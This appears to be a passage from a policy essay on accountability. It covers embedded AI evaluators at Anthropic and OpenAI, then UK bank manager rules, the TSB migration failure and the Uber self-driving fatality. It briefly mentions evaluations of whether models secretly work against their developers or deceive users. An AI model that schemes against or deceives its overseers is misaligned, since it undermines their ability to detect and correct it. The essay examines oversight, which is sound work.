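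Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started to receive this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators.

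| Evaluator | What it examines | Who can limit what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk reports, and how far AI speeds up its research | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
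| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |

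In every case the company being examined chose the evaluator. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves each Transluce employee who will work there and can reject candidates over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Security screening is reasonable when visitors will see unreleased models, but the same power would let a company keep out an expert it found inconvenient, and outsiders would have trouble telling which reason was the real one.

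The funding creates less of a conflict of interest than it did in Gujarat. Donors fund METR, although AI companies have given it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and desks. Anthropic, however, pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when announcing the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more from each company over five years. A consultancy that invests that much in a line of work has a strong interest in keeping its best-known client.

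### Independence and access

Social ties, as well as money, can make an auditor dependent on the firm it checks. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that such ties would probably force METR to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it.

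The point about power is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI laboratory, can't send its supervisor away. METR's record also suggests that social ties have not made it lenient, since it has criticised Anthropic in a way that TÜV Rheinland never criticised PIP. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

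OpenAI gives its evaluators less access than it promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's evaluators can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

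This matters because at PIP the staff knew about the silicone, while the auditor saw only what the company had prepared. An OpenAI engineer worried about a test result has little reason to raise it with an evaluator if the company will be told first. OpenAI replied to NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

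Another restriction covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo Research. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. The restriction fairly protects OpenAI from office gossip, and a published refusal would be embarrassing. But OpenAI still has a say over which of its employees' statements count as evidence.

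Even limited access has advantages over eight visits by appointment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and it is hard to keep up a pretence for that long. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. If TÜV Rheinland had asked for PIP's purchase records and published PIP's refusal, the fraud might have ended years earlier.

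Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This kind of help may well make the models safer, but it would be a mistake to count it as an audit.

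### Redaction, delay and the missing forum

The first large report from these arrangements shows how much redaction matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace seen between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR used its right to tell readers about this.

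Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other AI developers move faster. It also argues more generally that some safety information would be useful to criminals, and that giving evaluators deep access is a substitute for publishing everything. These are serious reasons. If the worry is that AI development is going too fast, publishing material that speeds it up would be self-defeating. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed.

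*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and shows what public readers can miss. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version, which METR could also read, added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible but gave a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

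Formal rights are a poor guide to how much an evaluator can publish. Earlier in the autumn, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. Anthropic could not veto METR's later assessment, yet that assessment lost most of its best evidence. This is probably because the earlier review relied on a single document, while the later one drew on some of Anthropic's most sensitive data. Deeper access may well leave the public less informed, even though the evaluator learns more.

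Redaction is not always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

OpenAI wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before the evaluators publish them, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is standard practice in computer security, where publishing a flaw before it is fixed lets attackers exploit it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security holes, which it would normally report to the developer in advance, from flaws in how a model behaves. The case for delay is much weaker for behavioral flaws, because attackers don't benefit from learning that a model sometimes deceives its users.

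Above all, the arrangements lack a forum with the power to impose consequences. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question executives but belongs to the organisation under review. Readers of the public reports can do little about the findings.

A British parliamentary committee has tried to act as such a forum. In late November it asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White called METR's findings serious and conceded that redaction "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

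Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's reasons count against publishing the evidence, but much less against showing it to a few legislators in confidence. Politicians do leak, and most lack the expertise to interpret training data, so a technical body such as the UK's AI Security Institute might be better suited to review it. Anthropic wrote in September that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable". It is hard to see how that can be true if no public body may examine what the evaluators saw.

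### Assignment, funding and liability for AI auditors

Copying the Gujarat design would be harder for AI, partly because the engineers there knew what they were measuring. They could measure the dust in each cubic metre of air from a chimney, and a second reading should roughly match the first. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies also don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra therefore considers it more important to publish the evidence so that many people can work out what it means. That would make heavy redaction even more harmful, because it slows the development of auditing methods.

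Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial solution in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. This makes the evaluators' job narrower and more manageable, and Apollo's four questions at OpenAI follow the same approach. But a company can choose claims that are easy to defend. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, has a similar limit because it proposes that outsiders check whether AI companies follow their own safety rules. TÜV Rheinland also checked PIP against PIP's own file.

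Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, and only a few organisations can currently evaluate the most advanced models. With four or five evaluators and about as many companies, a lottery would often assign an evaluator without the right expertise. A public body could still choose each company's evaluator from an approved list, or make evaluators rotate every few years. Researchers whom nobody appointed can also help. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for legal protection for outsiders who find and report flaws in AI systems in good faith. A company cannot pick lenient critics if anyone is free to test its models, although outsiders can usually test only models that are available to the public.

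Central funding looks easier, since Anthropic already favours it. Each developer could pay a levy in proportion to its spending on computing, and an independent board could distribute the money. Re-checking would probably be the most valuable addition, and it would not require anyone to publish secrets. A second evaluator could receive a random sample of the evidence behind a report, including the redacted parts, and state publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. Readers of the current reports have to take METR's word, and although METR has earned some trust, re-checking is meant to spare them from relying on it.

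It would also guard against a harder problem, a company that sets out to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should hold up even against deception. PIP would have passed at the lower levels. A public report that stated the level would at least stop a company from presenting a brief, cooperative review as proof of safety.

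The French judgments show the appeal of making auditors liable for careless audits, as thousands of women had nobody else to claim from. The risk of a large award also gives an auditor a reason to inspect a company's accounts. But METR and Transluce are small nonprofits that could not pay for a disaster, and the threat of liability might lead them to leave the field or examine as little as possible. Accenture could pay, so full liability might leave AI auditing to a few large consultancies that also want to sell other services to the companies they audit.

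Some proposals would instead reduce the developer's liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball suggests that government-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give companies a strong reason to accept inspection, which voluntary schemes otherwise lack. But someone hurt by a misuse that better safeguards would have prevented might then have to sue the certifier, or a customer with no money.

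Such a trade would be fair to that person only if the law required the certifier to carry insurance and set a minimum for what it must inspect, including records the company has not prepared for it. European law already required notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to carry liability insurance unless the state covered them, but it gave them no general duty to examine PIP's business records. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI don't issue certificates, and no law lets either company use the evaluators' reports as a defence, so for now both companies are as exposed to lawsuits as they were before the evaluators arrived.

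## British banks: putting a named manager behind each duty

Since 2016, British rules have made banks record in advance which manager is responsible for what, whereas auditors report on companies and courts mostly order companies to pay. Parliament wanted these records because the government had spent up to £133 billion rescuing banks in the financial crisis, and regulators had punished very few of the people who ran them.

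The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that senior bankers had avoided accountability with two excuses. The main one was ignorance. The commission suspected that this was sometimes deliberate, because executives knew that regulators would not punish them for what they could not see. Those who could not plead ignorance said that everyone had taken the decision together. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects committed the murder together.

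### Why ignorance used to work

Under the earlier Approved Persons Regime, the regulator vetted people before they took up important posts but paid little attention to them afterwards. No document had to set out clearly what each person was responsible for. To punish a senior manager, the regulator had to trace the misconduct up through committees and layers of delegation and show that this manager should have stopped it. It could act only against people it had approved, which left out many people involved in rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate.

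The regulator's first public attempt to penalise a senior manager purely for poor supervision failed. It fined John Pottage, who ran the British wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS, £100,000 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure the business followed the rules. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2012, Pinsent Masons reported. A manager could reasonably conclude that asking for a risk report and reading it would only create evidence against them. TÜV Rheinland had much the same incentive when it inspected PIP.

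### Who answers for what

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced the old rules for banks in March 2016 and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

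| Step | What happens | Excuse it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator approves each senior manager for a specific role | "I wasn't really in charge" |
| Prescribed responsibilities | The bank assigns every duty on the regulators' list, such as outsourcing or whistleblowing, to a senior manager | "It was nobody's job" |
| Statement of responsibilities | Each manager has a document listing their own duties | "I didn't know it was mine" |
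| Responsibilities map | The bank shows how all the duties and reporting lines fit together, so that gaps are visible | "It fell between two departments" |
| Duty to take reasonable steps | The manager must try to prevent breaches in their own area | "Nobody told me" |

Below the senior managers, the bank itself must certify every year that other staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

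Boards can still take decisions together, and managers can still delegate. The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* called delegation sensible and necessary in a large organisation, as long as it does not dilute the responsibility of the people at the top. A manager in charge of outsourcing may send a team to check a supplier. If the supplier fails, the regulator will ask whether the manager picked competent people, read their reports and acted on the warnings. Managers can no longer defend themselves simply by saying they didn't know about a problem, because the regulator can ask why they didn't know.

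### The reversed burden of proof

The commission wanted to go further by letting a regulator fine or ban a manager unless the manager proved they had taken all reasonable steps. The regulator would first have to win a case against the bank and show that the manager was responsible for the area concerned. Parliament put a version of this proposal into law in 2013.

An invented example shows why the burden of proof mattered. Suppose 100 managers ran departments that broke the rules. Records prove that 30 were careless and that 20 did all they could. The records for the other 50 are inconclusive, but half of those managers were careless. If the regulator must prove carelessness, it can punish only the 30, and 25 careless managers escape. If managers must prove they did all they could, the regulator can punish 80, including 25 who did nothing wrong. Each rule produces 25 mistakes, but the second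 also gives managers a strong reason to keep records, so fewer cases would stay unclear.

The reversal of the burden of proof never took effect. In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would drop the reversal before the regime started the following March (Kingsley Napley, 2015). HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) set out the replacement, a legal duty on senior managers to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The regulator had to prove that a manager had not taken those steps.

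The minister responsible, Harriett Baldwin, defended the change in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [Lords]* (2016). The government was extending the regime to some 60,000 firms, most of them small. She thought a reversed burden would be disproportionate for them, and that keeping it only for banks would be unfair to banks. She also quoted Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, who doubted that the reversal would survive a human rights challenge and feared it would lead to box-ticking. Bailey had denied being "cowed by the lawyers", according to Central Banking's *BoE’s Bailey defends dropping reverse burden of proof*. Andrew Tyrie, who had chaired the commission, told the debate that the regulators' support for the change had surprised members of his committee, many of whom would otherwise have taken a different view. The Labour opposition objected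 to dropping the reversal at all.

Baldwin's fairness argument is weak, because taxpayers had rescued banks, not mortgage brokers. Bailey's is better. A power that fails in court the first time a regulator uses it is of little use, and careful managers who kept poor notes would have had a real grievance. But the regime lost its strongest tool for dealing with missing evidence because of a legal risk that no court ever ruled on.

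### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's system. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run the new platform with subcontractors. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company.

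The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) shows how assurances passed up this chain. On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It cited written confirmations from three of its four most critical subcontractors and said it expected no trouble getting the fourth. Nearly all these letters mentioned outstanding tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca attested to the board that SABIS was ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the SABIS letter.

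TSB switched systems over the following weekend. The data transferred intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve completely. The bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022.

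Four months later the PRA fined Abarca as well. It started with 15% of his £777,357 income for the year before the failure, or £116,600, and cut this by 30% because he settled early, leaving £81,620. His failure was accepting SABIS's letter without enough checking, even though earlier, smaller launches on the new platform had gone badly. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017.

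At Grenfell, each firm could point to a document from the next one. Abarca had a letter of this kind, but the PRA fined him anyway. It held that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions, and that it wasn't enough for the subcontractors' contracts to comply with its outsourcing rules. The rule he broke has almost the same wording as the one in the Pottage case, so the wording can't explain why his fine stood when Pottage's was overturned. The written responsibilities probably helped, since the PRA could quote them instead of reconstructing his job. But Abarca settled, and a tribunal might have been more sympathetic.

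Abarca was TSB's most senior technology executive, so he was hardly mid-ranking, and he had real authority over the migration, so he wasn't in a moral crumple zone. Some see the case as proof that the regime punishes technical staff and spares their bosses, a complaint that has more force when applied to the people above him. A full migration was a central aim of Sabadell's takeover, and TSB's directors approved the migration on the strength of one paragraph about the main supplier, without the supplier's letter in their papers. The chief executive, Paul Pester, left that September, but regulators did not fine him.

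The directors could truthfully say that the responsible manager had told them the supplier was ready. Naming one manager stops blame from passing further down the chain, but it also gives everyone above that manager a good excuse. The regulators could reduce this problem by expecting directors to examine the evidence behind an attestation when a failure would cut customers off from their money.

### Few fines, better behaviour?

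Fines under the regime are rare. Between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. By April 2022 it had 47 open investigations into senior managers, and the law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, expected more fines within two years. But new investigations into senior managers fell from 12 in 2022 to 11 in 2023 and one in the first ten months of 2024, according to figures obtained by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Ashurst reports seven more by July 2025, three of them into chief executives.

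The FCA describes this as concentrating on fewer cases and finishing them faster. In the year to March 2026, 56% of the enforcement cases it closed ended in action, up from 42% the year before, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* (2026). But it closed far fewer cases, so the number that ended in action fell from 34 to 20. These figures cover all enforcement, not only cases against senior managers.

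Chief executives can be penalised too. Browne Jacobson notes that Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive, was fined in 2025 for failing to deal with the FCA openly and with integrity over his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. But that case was about Staley's own candour, and regulators can prove much more easily that an executive misled them than that the executive supervised other people badly.

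A sanction that regulators seldom use may still work if managers behave better to avoid it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed 140 firms, and about 95% reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* describes a survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. That survey also found more caution about risk, but less sign of change among other staff.

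Both surveys asked people who had reasons to answer favourably. Firms were unlikely to tell their regulator that its main reform had achieved nothing, and the trade association was unlikely to report that its members were as reckless as before. There was also no comparison group, because the regime applied to all banks at once, alongside new rules on pay and capital. The PRA's evaluation is more informative where it failed to find an effect. The PRA could not show that the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures, and firms were making only limited use of the system for reporting staff misconduct. Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, concluded that the regime is fit for its purpose in principle but falls short in practice.

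The PRA's supervisors value the regime because it helps them establish who is responsible for a new risk and press that person for answers. The PRA regards it as a tool of supervision more than of punishment. The regime therefore seems to have made it routine for managers to explain themselves, even though fines are rare. Outsiders can't see most of these conversations, so they have to rely on the PRA's account of how useful they are.

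Managers also learned to protect themselves. Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016) reported that bank staff were acting more defensively and that fewer people wanted senior jobs. Some bankers played down their importance to stay outside the rules, according to Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in*. The PRA found in 2020 that the early nervousness had faded. A good deal of paperwork remains. Many firms have a "reasonable steps framework", a system for recording what each manager did, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) notes that some are now revisiting theirs.

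Such records are a policy strategy in Hood's sense, but they may still be useful. A manager who has to write down why a supplier is ready may notice that the evidence is thin. Records that help a careful manager defend a decision can also help show that another manager was careless. TSB's paperwork failed as a defence because the PRA read the letters closely and compared them with what SABIS had finished. That took until five years after the migration, and a busier regulator might have accepted the attestation without checking it.

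### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government, the PRA and the FCA consulted in 2025 on making the regime lighter, and they aim to halve its burden on firms. The regulators made the first changes through their own rules, and most took effect on 24 April 2026. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) includes changes to criminal record checks, temporary appointments, references, statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps.

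Larger changes need an act of Parliament, and the King's Speech in May 2026 announced a bill (Forvis Mazars, *PS26/6*, 2026). HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* proposes to remove the certification of other staff from statute, end the legal requirement to recertify them every year and require a regulator's advance approval for fewer roles. The regulators could then write a lighter version of certification into their own rulebooks.

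The proposed changes would keep the parts that mattered in the TSB case, where a named manager had written duties and had to take reasonable steps. Dropping the annual certificate may do little harm, because one that a bank renews automatically probably deters nobody. But the certificate covers staff below the senior managers, where UK Finance found the least evidence of better behaviour, so a replacement ought to do more to improve how they behave. The commission had warned in 2013 that measures passed while memories of the crisis were fresh could be weakened once the economy improved and those memories faded.

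### American executives who sign the accounts

Salem and Roche (2019) contrast Britain's far-reaching reform with more gradual change in the United States since the crisis. American law had already made executives personally responsible in the narrower field of company reporting. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and finance chief of each listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must also state that they have evaluated the controls meant to keep them informed, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. Knowingly certifying a false report can lead to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

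Prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. He argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. In 2009 a judge in a shareholder lawsuit ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

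Evidence on whether the signatures improved the accounts is mixed. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied a 2002 order that made several hundred of the largest companies certify their accounts, and found that investors hardly reacted. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found that shares in bank holding companies did rise when their chiefs certified the accounts. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the Act companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to raise reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Those decisions may be worse for the company, but they aren't false statements. The Act also changed much else at the same time, including the supervision of auditors, so the shift can't all be attributed to the signatures.

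### AI in banks and at AI developers

Britain has no AI-specific law, so existing financial rules govern how banks use AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said regulators were not doing enough about the risks. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance the regulator expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that the committee also wanted to know how far managers should understand the AI systems they answer for.

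According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's reply pointed to its 2024 AI Update, which explains how the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, a set of rules on treating customers well, apply to AI. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) describes an industry largely content with this approach and notes that new standards would overlap with existing ones. A bank can't escape the regime by handing a decision to software, but "reasonable steps" is a vague standard for a system whose individual decisions even its developer may be unable to explain. A manager who doesn't know what the regulator expects will tend to collect documents.

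The TSB case suggests that a manager who accepts a developer's test results without checking how the model performs on the bank's own customers is making much the same mistake as Abarca, who relied on a supplier's letter. The manager does not need to understand the model's inner workings, but should know how often it goes wrong, which customers it fails and who can switch it off.

Banks may find it harder to get that information from an AI developer than TSB did from SABIS. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, while a large AI developer has many thousands of customers and little reason to share its records with one of them. The Treasury Committee therefore also urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would give financial regulators direct powers over them and help with the part of the risk that no bank manager can control.

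California nearly imposed a similar duty on AI developers. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to put senior staff in charge of compliance and to send the state's attorney general an annual statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An early version made a false statement perjury, but the bill's sponsor removed the criminal penalty after the industry objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Plaintiffs can already sue executives personally, as some have sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but without a written duty they face the problem that caused the regulator to lose the Pottage case.

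Written duties would probably have helped at Boeing, whose chief project engineer approved the MCAS redesign without knowing its risks. An AI developer could name one person who decides on each release, one who must pass bad test results to outside evaluators and one who keeps old versions of the model for investigators. British banks take their written lists of managers' duties seriously because a regulator can demand the evidence behind them and fine or ban the person named. Without such a regulator, an AI developer's list would mainly help the company decide whom to dismiss.

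## Automated driving: blaming the driver or the company

British banks must record in advance which manager is responsible for a supplier's system. Road law has seldom needed such a record, because it holds the person in the driving seat responsible for what the car does. That makes sense when the person is driving, but when software does most of the driving, the rule lets the company behind the software blame the person in the seat. In the United States, two well-known deaths had very different consequences for the companies involved. Britain has passed a law to replace the rule.

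### What the software detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driving seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's own data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

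| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
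| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software couldn't predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber did train its drivers to expect such people, using motorised dummies on a closed course.

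Uber deliberately included the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave time for the software to check the hazard or for the driver to take over, but the software didn't warn the driver that it had begun. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second. Even after the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it slowed the car gently, even though braking harder would reduce the speed of impact and might save someone's life.

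Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. The companies solved both problems after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path across the road, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the system would probably have performed somewhat worse on the road.

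### The driver and her employer

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her then. In a later test under the same street lights, a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at 45 mph. The officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

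Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage unless somebody had reported a problem. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers using their phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

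The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing under the influence of drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law the agency does not assign blame, and nobody may use its reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

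### One prosecution

The local prosecutor's office had partnered with Uber, so it passed the decision on charges to another county, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. The decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's supervision. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, Fortune (2019) reported, so no civil jury considered those findings either.

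Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

There may have been good legal reasons not to prosecute Uber. Poor management alone is usually not a crime, and a prosecutor would have had to show that particular decisions by the company were criminal. But Polk didn't give any reasons. A prosecutor is one of the forums where a company might have to account for its conduct, and Polk's decision not to prosecute also needed an explanation.

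### Was Vasquez in a moral crumple zone?

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, automation did most of the routine work, and people blamed the operators for mishandling a few confusing minutes.

Criminal blame for the Tempe crash fell on the operator alone, much as Elish would predict. But Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies. She had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear view, and her whole job was to use them. Uber banned phones in its cars, and Arizona bans drivers from watching video. People who monitor a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of that complacency. But she chose to start her show before she reached the public road, and it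 would be condescending to treat her as a helpless component.

But her fault doesn't clear Uber. The company had caught other drivers doing the same thing, so it could predict that some would, and it removed the colleague who might have stopped her. It also relied on the driver as its main protection in an emergency while giving her no warning of one. A more modest version of Elish's idea still holds, which is that somebody can deserve blame and still receive other people's share of it. It is impossible to know whether Uber would have escaped charges if Vasquez had been watching the road, but prosecutors would have had nobody else in the car to charge.

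### A jury divides the blame

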